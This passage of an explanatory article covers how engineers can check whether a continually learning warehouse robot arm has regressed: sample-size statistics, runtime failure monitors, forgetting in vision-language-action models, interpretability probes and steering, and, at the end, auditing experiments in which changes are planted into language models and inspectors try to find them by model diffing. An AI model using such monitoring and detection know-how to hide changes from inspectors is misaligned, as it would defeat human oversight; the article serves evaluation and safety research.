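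The researchers tried STEP on two checkpoints from a single training run. One folded a red towel in 56% of attempts and the other in 92%. They had run 50 attempts with each checkpoint, but STEP needed only 19 to 23 with each to show which was better, depending on the maximum they set. They also compared two publicly available VLAs at putting a carrot on a plate. One succeeded in 68% of 100 attempts and the other in 76%, and neither STEP nor any competing method could show which was better. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if those were the true rates, a confident answer would require a maximum of about 500 attempts per policy.

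A test can miss a real difference between the two versions, and an operator who wants the arm back at work has a motive to treat that result as evidence that nothing changed. It is fairer for the engineers to choose the largest fall in success rate they would accept, say five percentage points, and pass the arm only if the results rule out a larger one. If both versions truly succeed in 95% of attempts, the same kind of calculation gives about 300 attempts per version for an 80% chance of passing. An arm tested with too few attempts will usually fail, so a small test works against the operator.

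### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose the final checkpoint completes 300 attempts without a serious failure. If its true rate of serious failure is p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With n attempts it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

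Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 1% for 300 clean attempts.

An arm that handles 1,000 cartons a day could therefore have ten serious failures a day and still pass this test one time in twenty. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the engineers would need 30,000 clean attempts, which would take three weeks without a pause at one attempt a minute. Repeating tasks is a good way to find common faults, but it takes a very large number of attempts to rule out rare ones.

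The attempts must also vary. Snyder and colleagues' towel test used five starting positions ten times each. This is a reasonable way to compare two policies, but 300 attempts with ten cartons are little evidence of how the arm will handle an eleventh, which it may crush every time.

### Averages and false alarms

Suppose the arm has ten kinds of task and used to succeed at each of them in 95% of attempts. After learning, it succeeds at nine of them in 97% of attempts and at the tenth, picking up soft bags, in 77%. Its average across the ten tasks is still 95%. The engineers would see the decline only if they counted successes for each task separately. About 40 attempts per version at picking up soft bags would probably reveal the drop.

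If engineers test 50 tasks separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 92%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate among the tests. Snyder and colleagues used it to compare two policies on three simulated tasks, allowing each test a 1% error rate for a total of 3%. Dividing 5% among 50 tasks would leave 0.1% for each test, and detecting a fall in success rate from 95% to 90% on one task would then take about 940 attempts per version instead of 430.

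Treating an alarm as a suspicion and running new attempts on that task alone often takes fewer attempts overall. A task that has not changed will raise an alarm in both rounds only about once in 400 times. However, real regressions also have to show up twice, so a fall with an 80% chance of detection in each round has only a 64% chance of being detected in both.

Watching the recordings can settle some cases faster than statistics. The Toyota researchers took policies with broad training and trained them further on single tasks. Under ordinary conditions, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on a single task from the start on 15 of 16 simulated tasks. The exception was turning a cup upside down, where the success rate was 33.5%, well below that of the same model before the further training. In 89 of the 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Freezing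 is a definite fault that engineers can investigate, and it would not be mistaken for chance variation.

### What the SOP and LWD results can support

AgiBot's fleet experiments are among the best evidence that robots can learn in use without getting worse. In *SOP*, the best variant succeeded in 94% of 200 attempts at restocking groceries, 96% of 50 at folding laundry and 98% of 50 at assembling boxes, which are large improvements over the starting model. These success rates are imprecise. For example, 49 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.

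The grocery test used a fixed set of 40 objects, five times each, and about 70% of them typically also appeared in the robots' training. The test is fair for a shop whose stock rarely changes, but it is weaker evidence about new products.

*SOP* also reports that laundry folding and box assembly ran for over 36 hours "without degradation". Training took about three hours, so the long runs appear to measure the endurance of a finished policy rather than continuous learning. Endurance matters because motors heat up and grippers wear, but hours are a poor substitute for a count of attempts and failures. If one robot folded a shirt every 500 seconds, the time limit in the main tests, it would fold about 260 shirts in 36 hours. Even 260 attempts without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of just over 1%.

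LWD's average of 0.95 combines two kinds of score. On the four grocery tasks, Wang and colleagues counted each episode as a success or a failure, and the final policy scored between 0.97 and 1.00. On the four long tasks, such as brewing tea, they scored each step, giving 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. The final policy scored between 0.89 and 0.93 on these tasks. On a five-step task, a robot could score 0.9 either by needing a retry on one step every time, which would still let it finish every episode, or by failing one step completely in every second episode, which would leave half its episodes without a properly completed task.

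In the same results, a competing method that learns from human corrections raised the average score over all eight tasks from 0.76 to 0.85, while its score on brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. A fall this small could easily be chance, but an inspector who saw only the average would have no reason to check.

### Skills that disappear

Engineers have known for decades that a neural network can lose old skills while it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Much of the apparent disagreement between recent measurements on vision-language-action models (VLAs) arises from whether the network keeps training on old data.

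*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two VLAs on simulated tasks, one after another. The researchers measured forgetting as the average fall in a task's success rate from when the model finished learning it to later checks, after it had learned other tasks. Some models practised on stored examples of old tasks while learning new ones, a method called experience replay.

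With a fifth of the old data stored, one VLA lost about 3 percentage points on average and the other gained slightly, while smaller policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points. With only 2% of the old data, the VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50. With no old data, the VLAs lost 56 to 76 points on the two sets of tasks where the researchers tried this. A technique that discourages changes to weights important for earlier tasks hardly helped.

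The paper acknowledges a weakness in this measure. A policy that never learned a task properly has little to forget, so a low forgetting score is a good result only if the success rate is also high.

Results from physical robots are similar. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found that a VLA severely forgot old skills when it learned from one set of real demonstrations after another without precautions. A well-chosen combination of replaying earlier data and rescaling the robot's movements preserved those skills. The paper also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a robot's own attempts largely avoided forgetting, so the training method matters as well as the data.

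Robot training can also remove abilities that no robot task measures. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested a vision-language model on questions about the objects in pictures before and after training on robot movements. The model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%, and mixing in an equal amount of general picture-and-question data did not prevent the loss. A score so close to zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise objects. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) also describes VLAs as largely losing their original vision-language abilities during robot training, and proposes restoring those abilities afterwards by merging the weights of two models.

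Most of that loss happens when a manufacturer first turns a vision-language model into a robot policy, so it would have happened before the picking arm was approved. It still matters to an inspector because packing the same cartons every day gives the arm no practice with unusual instructions, such as "leave the torn one", and a test of ordinary orders would not reveal that the arm could no longer follow such instructions.

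SOP and LWD both mix older data into their training, and LWD also freezes the vision-language part of the policy while the robots learn during use. Both precautions should limit forgetting on the tasks in the mixture. According to *SOP*, how a fleet can keep acquiring new skills without forgetting is an open question.

For the picking arm, the inspector should ask what old data the learner used and then test tasks the arm did not practise during the two weeks. If it packed no glass bottles in that time, the test should include packing them. Testing only recent tasks would leave out the skills most at risk.

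A regression of this kind may be easy to repair. In the simulated experiments, a little further training quickly restored skills that the VLAs seemed to have lost, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was still in the network. However, the arm could still drop bottles until engineers repair it.

### Detecting a fall in performance during use

A count of successes records only whether each episode succeeded. If the robot also receives a score at every moment, engineers can detect problems with fewer episodes. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) uses the reward, the number that reinforcement learning tries to increase, as this score.

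They first record many episodes of a trained policy under normal conditions. From these they calculate the average reward at each moment of an episode, how much it varies, and how strongly rewards at different moments rise and fall together. The test then combines new rewards into a weighted sum,

s = W · X, with W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹.

X is the list of rewards, Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. If the rewards at different moments were unrelated, each would get a weight of one divided by its variance, so a moment with a variance of 1 would count 100 times as much as one with a variance of 100. A small fall at a normally steady moment can be stronger evidence than a large fall at an erratic one, but a plain average gives both moments the same weight.

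The test raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers draw whole episodes at random from the normal recordings and join them into thousands of simulated histories. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations between neighbouring moments. The researchers then run the test on each history and choose the threshold at which 5% of the histories raise a false alarm within a set number of episodes. The test can use a few recent episodes to detect a sudden fall and a longer period to detect a slight one.

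Greenberg and Mannor tried this on simulations of a pendulum, a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. When they raised the penalty for using the motors, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. For the pendulum, a test based on the plain average missed the change even when the penalty had tripled.

Weighting the rewards can also make a change harder to detect. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted test was less effective. The researchers therefore ran several tests side by side, including one based on the plain average, which never performed much worse than the best single test.

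The method assumes a fixed policy, so it suits a stopped arm better than one that is still learning. The engineers would need a suitable score for every moment of a pick, such as progress towards the box minus a penalty for excessive grip force. They can then record the approved checkpoint's scores, run the final checkpoint under the same conditions, and look for lower scores. The test can only find problems that lower this score.

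### Monitoring each attempt

A runtime monitor checks for errors while the robot is working and can halt it so a person can step in. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that use explicit logical rules from those that use less precise signs of trouble, such as unfamiliar situations or the output of a vision-language model.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that needs no examples of failure. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time and can be compared. In familiar situations, these plans tend to agree. If they keep switching between going left and going right around an obstacle, the robot is probably about to hit it.

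A single pair of plans is weak evidence, because these policies choose partly at random among reasonable options. Sentinel therefore draws many possible plans at each step and measures how far their distribution has moved since the previous step. It keeps a running total of these distances and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful practice episodes stayed below.

This part of Sentinel does not take the robot's goal into account. In simulated tests where policies mostly failed smoothly, for example by drifting away from the task, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia adds a vision-language model that uses the video, a description of the task and the time elapsed to judge whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two parts caught 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. The vision-language model took 14 seconds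 on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but much too slow for one about to crush something.

Across all the experiments, Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair under a table, it detected all ten failed attempts and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. Ten failures is a small sample, and a detector that misses about a quarter of failures would still catch all ten one time in twenty.

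The plan-comparison part has a proven limit on how often it raises false alarms during successful episodes, provided that they resemble the practice ones. There is no such guarantee for catching failures, and Agia notes that one would require examples of failure as well as success.

Engineers would have to recalibrate Sentinel's alarm level for the final checkpoint, but running the monitor at its old setting first might be worthwhile. If the arm succeeds as often as before but its plans have become much less steady, the inspector has found a change in behaviour that the success rate does not show.

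### When conditions change

Everything from the 430 attempts to the alarm levels depends on the test conditions resembling those to come. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and its effect can be far larger than any effect of learning. In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues had a robot clean up a spill under two sets of conditions, using the same policy with unchanged weights. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with a white towel and a short blue mug, like those in training, but in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

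A change in conditions can also make a fault disappear. The Toyota policy that froze in 89 of 200 attempts to turn over a cup did not freeze when the researchers altered the simulated conditions. Tests under unusual conditions therefore cannot replace tests under ordinary ones, even if they seem more demanding.

More attempts reduce random error, but they don't show how the robot will behave in conditions the test left out. A robot that completes thirty thousand picks without error under the lights of a test bay may still fail often beside a sunny loading door. Waymo's driverless taxis had further incidents after software repairs that had passed testing.

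The engineers can choose the test conditions deliberately by drawing starting positions at random from the warehouse's logs, adding goods that were out of stock during the two weeks, and repeating part of the test with a new gripper and a slightly displaced camera. The test report should list these conditions so that the operator can recognise ones the test didn't cover, such as a new supplier's glossy cartons. It should also name the checkpoint, because once the arm starts learning again, it no longer runs the version that was tested.

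## Reading the internal activity of robot control models

Repeated tests can show that the picking arm now drops glass bottles, but they don't explain the fault and can't cover every object the arm will handle. An inspector may want to look inside the network for the cause, or for a weakness that no test has triggered. This involves studying the network's activations, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. They developed most of its methods on language models and have applied them to vision-language-action models (VLAs) only since about 2025.

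### From recordings to named features

Two VLAs appear in most of the studies. OpenVLA is a single network of seven billion weights that produces movements one number at a time, much as a language model produces words. π₀.₅, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements. Researchers mostly run both on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

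The network splits its input into tokens, which are small image patches or pieces of words, and processes them in successive stages called layers. Researchers first run the robot through many episodes while software copies the activations from chosen layers. In the vision-language part of π₀.₅, each token has 2,048 activations in every layer.

Researchers who know what they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. They first label each recorded moment, for example as "gripper open" or "gripper closed", and train the probe to predict those labels. A typical probe only multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. The researchers then test the probe on recordings that were not used to train it.

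A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds each list of activations, h, from a stock of features:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as h. Its z measures how active the feature is at that moment, and b is a constant. The autoencoder keeps only the largest z values, often 64 or 100 of them, and sets the rest to zero. This makes each feature more likely to represent something specific, but researchers have to name the features themselves by looking at the moments when each is most active. If a feature becomes active whenever the gripper closes on an object, they might call it "grasp".

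The last step is to intervene on a feature while the robot works. Researchers strengthen the feature by adding a multiple of it to the activations, so that h becomes h + αf, where α sets the strength. They suppress it by setting its z to zero. If the feature's name is right, the robot's movement should change in a way that fits the name.

### Why a reading needs an intervention

Suppose two activations, x and y, reach the picking arm's final layer, which computes the grip force as 3x + 0y. If y is 1 for fragile cartons and 0 for sturdy ones, a probe can identify every fragile carton from y, even though y has no effect on how hard the arm grips. Something similar can happen in a real network, because it carries much of the image from layer to layer whether or not the later layers need it.

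In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from OpenVLA and π₀.₅ to predict how LIBERO attempts would turn out. The probes worked, but so did probes on DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image networks that do not control robots. A successful probe may therefore be using only information available in the image.

An intervention can distinguish the two activations in the grip example, since changing x alters the grip and changing y does not. Any large disturbance can spoil a movement, so researchers also add a random pattern of the same size as a control. If the random pattern has the same effect, the feature's supposed meaning does not explain the effect.

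### Steering speed, height and grasping

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, labelled neurons in a VLA without training an autoencoder. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. The step that converts a language model's activations into words can show which words each list makes more likely. They grouped neurons linked to words such as "fast", "slow" or "up" and held each group's activity at a chosen level. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones.

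The researchers then steered a physical UR5 robot arm running π₀-FAST, a relative of π₀.₅. They had first trained the model on 75 demonstrations in which the arm lifted a toy penguin to various heights, with instructions that did not mention height. In ten attempts per setting, steering with the "low" group of neurons produced the lowest lifts and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Steering with the "high" group made little difference. In a similar test of speed, the "slow" group reduced the commanded movements and the "fast" group did not, but the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, never the steered ones. The physical evidence for steering is therefore limited to lowering the height of lifts on one task.

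In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on π₀.₅ and OpenVLA. They inspected a random sample of 120 features by hand and matched 95 of them to a recognisable event or scene. One feature of π₀.₅ was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Strengthening this feature in three simulated tasks made the arm move to the object and hover there without picking it up. Strengthening another feature, active while the arm carried an object, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one of these runs, the arm pushed the basket out of the way.

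These changes fit the names well, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause them. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with an equally clear pattern of activity had small or unpredictable effects on movement, so a feature's name is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

Most of the features were also very narrow. Swann and colleagues call a feature "memorized" if it responds to a particular episode or scene, and "general" if it responds to the same kind of event in many episodes. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula that estimates the probability that a feature is general. For LIBERO, it first computes a score:

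s = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × duration.

"Onsets" is how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active. "Coverage" is the share of all episodes in which it is active, "peak" is its typical maximum, and "duration" is the share of an episode that one activation lasts. The probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A feature with a peak of 0.5 that switches on twice in 99% of episodes, for a tenth of the episode each time, gets a probability of 83%. A feature with the same peak that is active in 1% of episodes and stays on for most of each one gets about 9%.

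In one layer of the LIBERO version of π₀.₅, the formula classed only 32 of 2,044 features as general. In the version trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots in varied places, it classed 104 of 2,046 that way. The difference between the versions is more informative than the exact shares, because the formula was fitted to very few examples and can mistake a general feature for a memorized one if the event is rare. The difference suggests that narrow experience produces narrow features. This may apply to the picking arm, which has just spent two weeks packing much the same cartons.

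### Instructions that are present but not always used

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers five VLAs and a sixth policy that takes no instructions. It draws on more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. In one experiment, a probe on the vision-language part of π₀.₅ identified the category of instruction with 99.3% accuracy.

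The robot's behaviour depended on the instruction much less than that figure suggests. When Grant and colleagues told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. They also replaced the object's name in the instruction without changing the scene, and across 460 episodes they detected no effect on where the gripper ended up.

They then removed the instruction altogether. The table shows success rates on two sets of LIBERO tasks. In the "object" set, the scene gives strong clues about what to do. In the "goal" set, ten tasks share one scene, so the image alone is not enough to determine which one the user wants.

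| Model | Object set, correct instruction | Object set, empty instruction | Goal set, correct instruction | Goal set, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, performed almost as well without the instruction when the scene made the task clear. SmolVLA, the smallest of the five models, fell from 89.2% to zero on the object set when the instruction was removed.

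An earlier abstract of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* described the language pathway as "read but not used", because empty instructions had not measurably lowered success. The latest version claims only that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene reveals the goal. The large drops in success in the table rule out the earlier claim and show how much a finding of "not used" depends on the tasks tested.

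Another experiment shows that π₀.₅ does use the instruction to choose between goals. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and the robot completed the intended task in 12 of 150 attempts. They then kept the filler, calculated one pattern from recordings made with the true instruction, and added it to the activations of an early layer. The robot now succeeded in 113 of 150 attempts. It succeeded in 6 of 150 with a random pattern of the same size and in 139 of 150 with the true instruction.

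This edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language part, but an earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed. Probes could still identify the instruction in late layers, so information can remain readable in layers where changing it no longer affects which task the robot chooses. An inspector who trained a probe on a late layer and tested the effect of changing the instruction only there could wrongly conclude that the robot ignores instructions.

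Training doesn't push a policy to use an instruction that adds nothing to the image. If each bin held only one kind of carton during the picking arm's two-week test, the arm could have stopped relying on the order without making a mistake. A probe might still read the order from the arm's internal activity as accurately as before. The inspector would learn more about whether the arm uses the order by putting two kinds of carton in the bin and ordering each in turn.

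### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues also tested what the activations in the action expert represent. They recorded the activations while π₀.₅ completed one task, then ran the robot on a different task and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the commanded movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the new task. Overwriting the activations with a random pattern of the same size did not have this effect.

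The same thing happened on a physical UR10e arm. With activations recorded during a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 attempts, even though its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. With the activations and instruction swapped, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 attempts and failed the rest because of its grip on the toy. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on air or picked up whatever was there.

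Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems from the numbers, because they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with recorded activations, which leaves little else to determine the movement. π₀.₅ starts each movement from random noise and refines it in steps. In simulation, when they also reused the noise from the recording, the output matched the recorded movement exactly. The intervention is therefore close to playing back a recording, which would send the arm to the old position even if the policy normally follows objects by sight. Without the recorded activations, the physical arm did reach for the object in its new place.

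A test without any intervention gives better evidence that π₀.₅ depends on positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the model's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when the objects in LIBERO scenes were moved. An inspector can test the picking arm similarly by shifting the bin a few centimetres.

For VLAs with a separate action expert, the replay experiments also suggest a rule for locating a fault. Disturbing the action expert tended to make the robot move decisively to the wrong place, while disturbing the vision-language part tended to make it stall. If the picking arm reaches for an empty corner of the bin without stalling, the action expert is a sensible place to look first. The rule comes from deliberate damage, and nobody has shown that it holds for faults that arise from learning.

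### When a feature is missing or has no effect

If an inspector finds no feature in the picking arm's control model that responds to fragile goods, the autoencoder may have lost it. Grant and colleagues trained one set of autoencoders on each of π₀.₅'s 50 action tokens separately and another on the average of all 50. The second set reproduced over 95% of the variation in the activations it was trained on. But when the researchers put its reconstructions back into the running policy, the success rate fell from 90% to 3%, compared with 81% for the first set. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

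Swann and colleagues also averaged over tokens, partly because storing every token from one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 DROID episodes. Their steering results are still valid because they added features to the original activations instead of replacing them. But their list may omit features that the policy needs.

Suppressing a feature can also have no visible effect even when the policy uses the information the feature carries. Across the five VLAs, suppressing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations that Grant and colleagues tried. They think the networks spread many concepts over several features, so the remaining features make up for the suppressed one. The inspector would need to suppress a whole group of features before concluding that the arm ignores fragility.

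When suppression has an effect, it may not be the expected one. The project page for *Not All Features Are Created Equal* shows a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When researchers suppressed its "open" features, it opened the bottom drawer instead. Either the "open" label was wrong or those features also helped the robot find its target.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) try to make the names given to features more reliable by linking features to events in the robot's movement. They find these events by grouping key moments with similar images, positions and timing. According to Grant and colleagues, suppressing these features made OpenVLA and π₀.₅ less successful, but an attempt to steer the policies by meaning failed. A fall in success is modest evidence that a feature's name is right, because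 many kinds of damage to a policy would also make it less successful.

### Tools built for language models

Some readings are wrong because the method does not suit the robot. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes this to the methods' reliance on convenient features of language models. In a language model, one shared stream of activations runs through similar layers, and one pass through the network produces each output. A single table converts activations into words, and researchers can check the result against a known correct word.

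VLAs lack between two and six of these conveniences, depending on their design. The tools still run on them and produce plausible numbers, but the numbers don't mean what they would in a language model. The guide sorts VLAs into seven types and explains where existing tools are safe to use, where they need a small adaptation, and where they must be re-engineered to work.

Several results in the experiments by Grant and colleagues depended on how they ran or scored the test. Because π₀.₅ refines random noise over several passes, replaying activations on the physical arm seemed to have only a weak effect until the researchers matched the noise as well. With GR00T N1.5, the replayed task won in 57% of cases when they compared commanded actions and left out near-ties, but in 7% when they compared the gripper's velocity and counted ties, so either figure alone could be mistaken for a finding about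 the robot.

Autoencoders reproduced 87% to 96% of the variation in the original OpenVLA's activations, but when these reconstructions replaced the activations in the running policy, the robot failed every attempt at all layers except the last. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value, and the errors build up from one choice to the next. The same kind of test on OpenVLA-OFT, which produces continuous outputs, gave 99.2% success.

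*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple tools can work well on a suitably designed model. In π₀.₅, the researchers accurately recovered movement-related features by taking a weighted sum of activations, as a probe does. Small corrections to those features reliably steered the robot while it kept responding to what it saw. Grant and colleagues note that these corrections changed the robot's grasp and its choice of object, and that the work included a physical robot.

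The same features were hard to separate in OpenVLA, but Swann and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes read object positions and actions from most of its layers with over 90% accuracy. The studies may have looked for different facts or set different standards. What counts as "readable" depends on the probe and the fact, so it is risky to apply the word to a whole model.

These positive results are consistent with the guide's warnings, since the guide also predicts that some tools will work on some designs. For the picking arm, the inspector should first test the chosen tool on something with a known answer. For example, a probe should distinguish an open gripper from a closed one, and strengthening a "move left" feature should move the arm left. A tool that fails such a check is no use for finding unknown changes.

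### Warning signs of failure

A signal can be a useful alarm even if it doesn't cause the robot's behaviour. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, blocked part of the camera's view, which cut OpenVLA's success rate on a set of long tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a probe on a middle layer to recognise the steps that come before a failure.

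The probe had an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen warning step above a randomly chosen ordinary one 97.2% of the time. A measure of disagreement between the robot's possible actions scored 0.496, about the same as random guessing (0.5).

The alarm would be less impressive in practice. Warning steps are rare, and only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged were real warning steps, averaged over possible alarm thresholds. The scores also come from failed episodes, so they don't measure how often the alarm would interrupt a successful one. When the researchers shook the camera view and used the probe without retraining it, its score fell to 0.689. A probe trained on one kind of trouble may detect another poorly, and it could get even worse as the robot keeps learning.

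Yang and Mokalla (2026), in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for signals of failure in the action expert of π₀.₅. The most useful signal was the confidence of a probe that reads the direction of the next movement. Probes for the gripper's state were weaker. A comparison with control probes trained on random labels showed that real directions were important to the signal. Each measure summarises a whole episode, so it could help sort recordings after a test period but would come too late to stop a bad grasp.

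Researchers have also tried steering robots towards the internal signals that accompany success, with mixed results. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a failed attempt with Octo, a smaller robot policy. Some of Octo's features were associated with good outcomes, and the researchers could easily select movements that scored higher on them, but the robot did not succeed more often. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares activations from successful and failed attempts at a task and steers the policy towards the successful pattern. Grant and colleagues report that this raised success in three VLAs. Only running the robot can show whether a feature that accompanies success also helps to produce it.

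### Before and after learning

None of these studies inspected one robot's policy before and after a period of learning during use. The closest ones compared models before and after ordinary training by engineers.

Häon and colleagues compared π₀-FAST with a version trained further on DROID. The largest changes were in the codes that stand for movements. Common words from DROID's instructions became only about 1.2 times as frequent among the words that the neurons favoured. Swann and colleagues followed π₀.₅ through training on DROID and found that its features gradually appeared in fewer episodes. The typical probability that a feature was general fell only from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. Swann and colleagues call for a more rigorous test. VLA-Trace (2026), as summarised by Grant and colleagues, followed π₀.₅ and OpenVLA across several checkpoints and found that the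 models could connect their actions to the visible scene but struggled with detailed instructions.

Grant and colleagues also gave the same images to the original OpenVLA and to OpenVLA-OFT and compared the average activations in each layer. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, layers 1 to 15 scored above 0.999, and the last layer scored between 0.917 and 0.938. This kind of comparison takes little compute, and an inspector could use it to find which layers of the picking arm's model changed most. It doesn't show whether the arm now grips glass differently.

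Comparing features takes more care, because training an autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce two separate lists of features with no obvious way to match them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that different robot models are hard to compare because individual activations mix several meanings and the models' architectures do not match. Two checkpoints of the picking arm do share an architecture, so the inspector can run both on the same logged images and apply one autoencoder to both sets of activations. The inspector must then check that the autoencoder still reconstructs the new activations well, because it cannot represent a pattern that appeared only after it was trained.

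Labels given to neurons may also stop being accurate as the robot learns. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a neuron's contribution can shift between models, between tasks and over time, so a neuron that meant "up" in one setting may behave differently in another. Suppose a probe for fragile cartons works on the approved checkpoint but fails on the final one. The arm may have lost the information or may now store it in a different pattern. The inspector can check by training a new probe on new recordings. If the new probe works, the inspector still has to intervene in both checkpoints and measure the grip force, because the arm may still encode that a carton is fragile but no longer handle it gently.

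## Experiments that test whether known changes can be found

Suppose an inspector has compared the internal state and behavior of the picking arm's two checkpoints and found nothing alarming. This is reassuring only if the inspection would have found a dangerous change had there been one. Researchers who study language models measure this directly by training a change they have chosen into a model, giving the model to inspectors who do not know what the change is, and counting how often the inspectors find it.

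The share of planted changes that inspectors find is the detection rate, d, and it determines how much a clean result is worth. Let c be the chance, before the inspection, that learning has done something harmful. If inspectors never raise a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)].

If c is 10%, an inspection that finds 90% of harmful changes lowers the chance to about 1%, while one that finds 35% lowers it only to about 7%.

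Some experiments include decoys, which are models without a planted change. Without them, an inspector who only has to say whether a model was altered could get a perfect detection rate by always saying yes.

The planted-change experiments described here all used language models, and some of their results may not carry over to robots. Researchers can often translate a change inside a language model into words, but there may be no words for a change in how the arm grips. They can also easily ask a language model thousands of questions, whereas each of the arm's attempts takes about a minute and may break something. Researchers usually plant a single, deliberate change, while two weeks of learning produces many small changes that nobody chose. The detection rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how well an inspector would do on a robot.

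### Subtracting the old model from the new one

Model diffing means comparing the internals or outputs of two versions of a model to find what changed. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have used it to study the effects of further training and to find vision features that appear when a text model learns to handle images too. The vision work is the most similar to studying a VLA, which starts out as a model that handles both images and text.

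Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this by plain subtraction. They run the old and new models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they record both models' activations in the middle layer, subtract, and average over the passages:

δ = average of (h_new − h_old).

The passages are unrelated to what the new model learned, so a large δ reflects a change that is present whatever text the model processes.

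The researchers read δ in two ways. First, they insert it into the model's activations partway through a simple prompt and note which words become likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they add a multiple of δ to the new model's activations while it answers an unrelated request. When they did this to the financial advice model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it suggested tripling the risk to earn higher returns.

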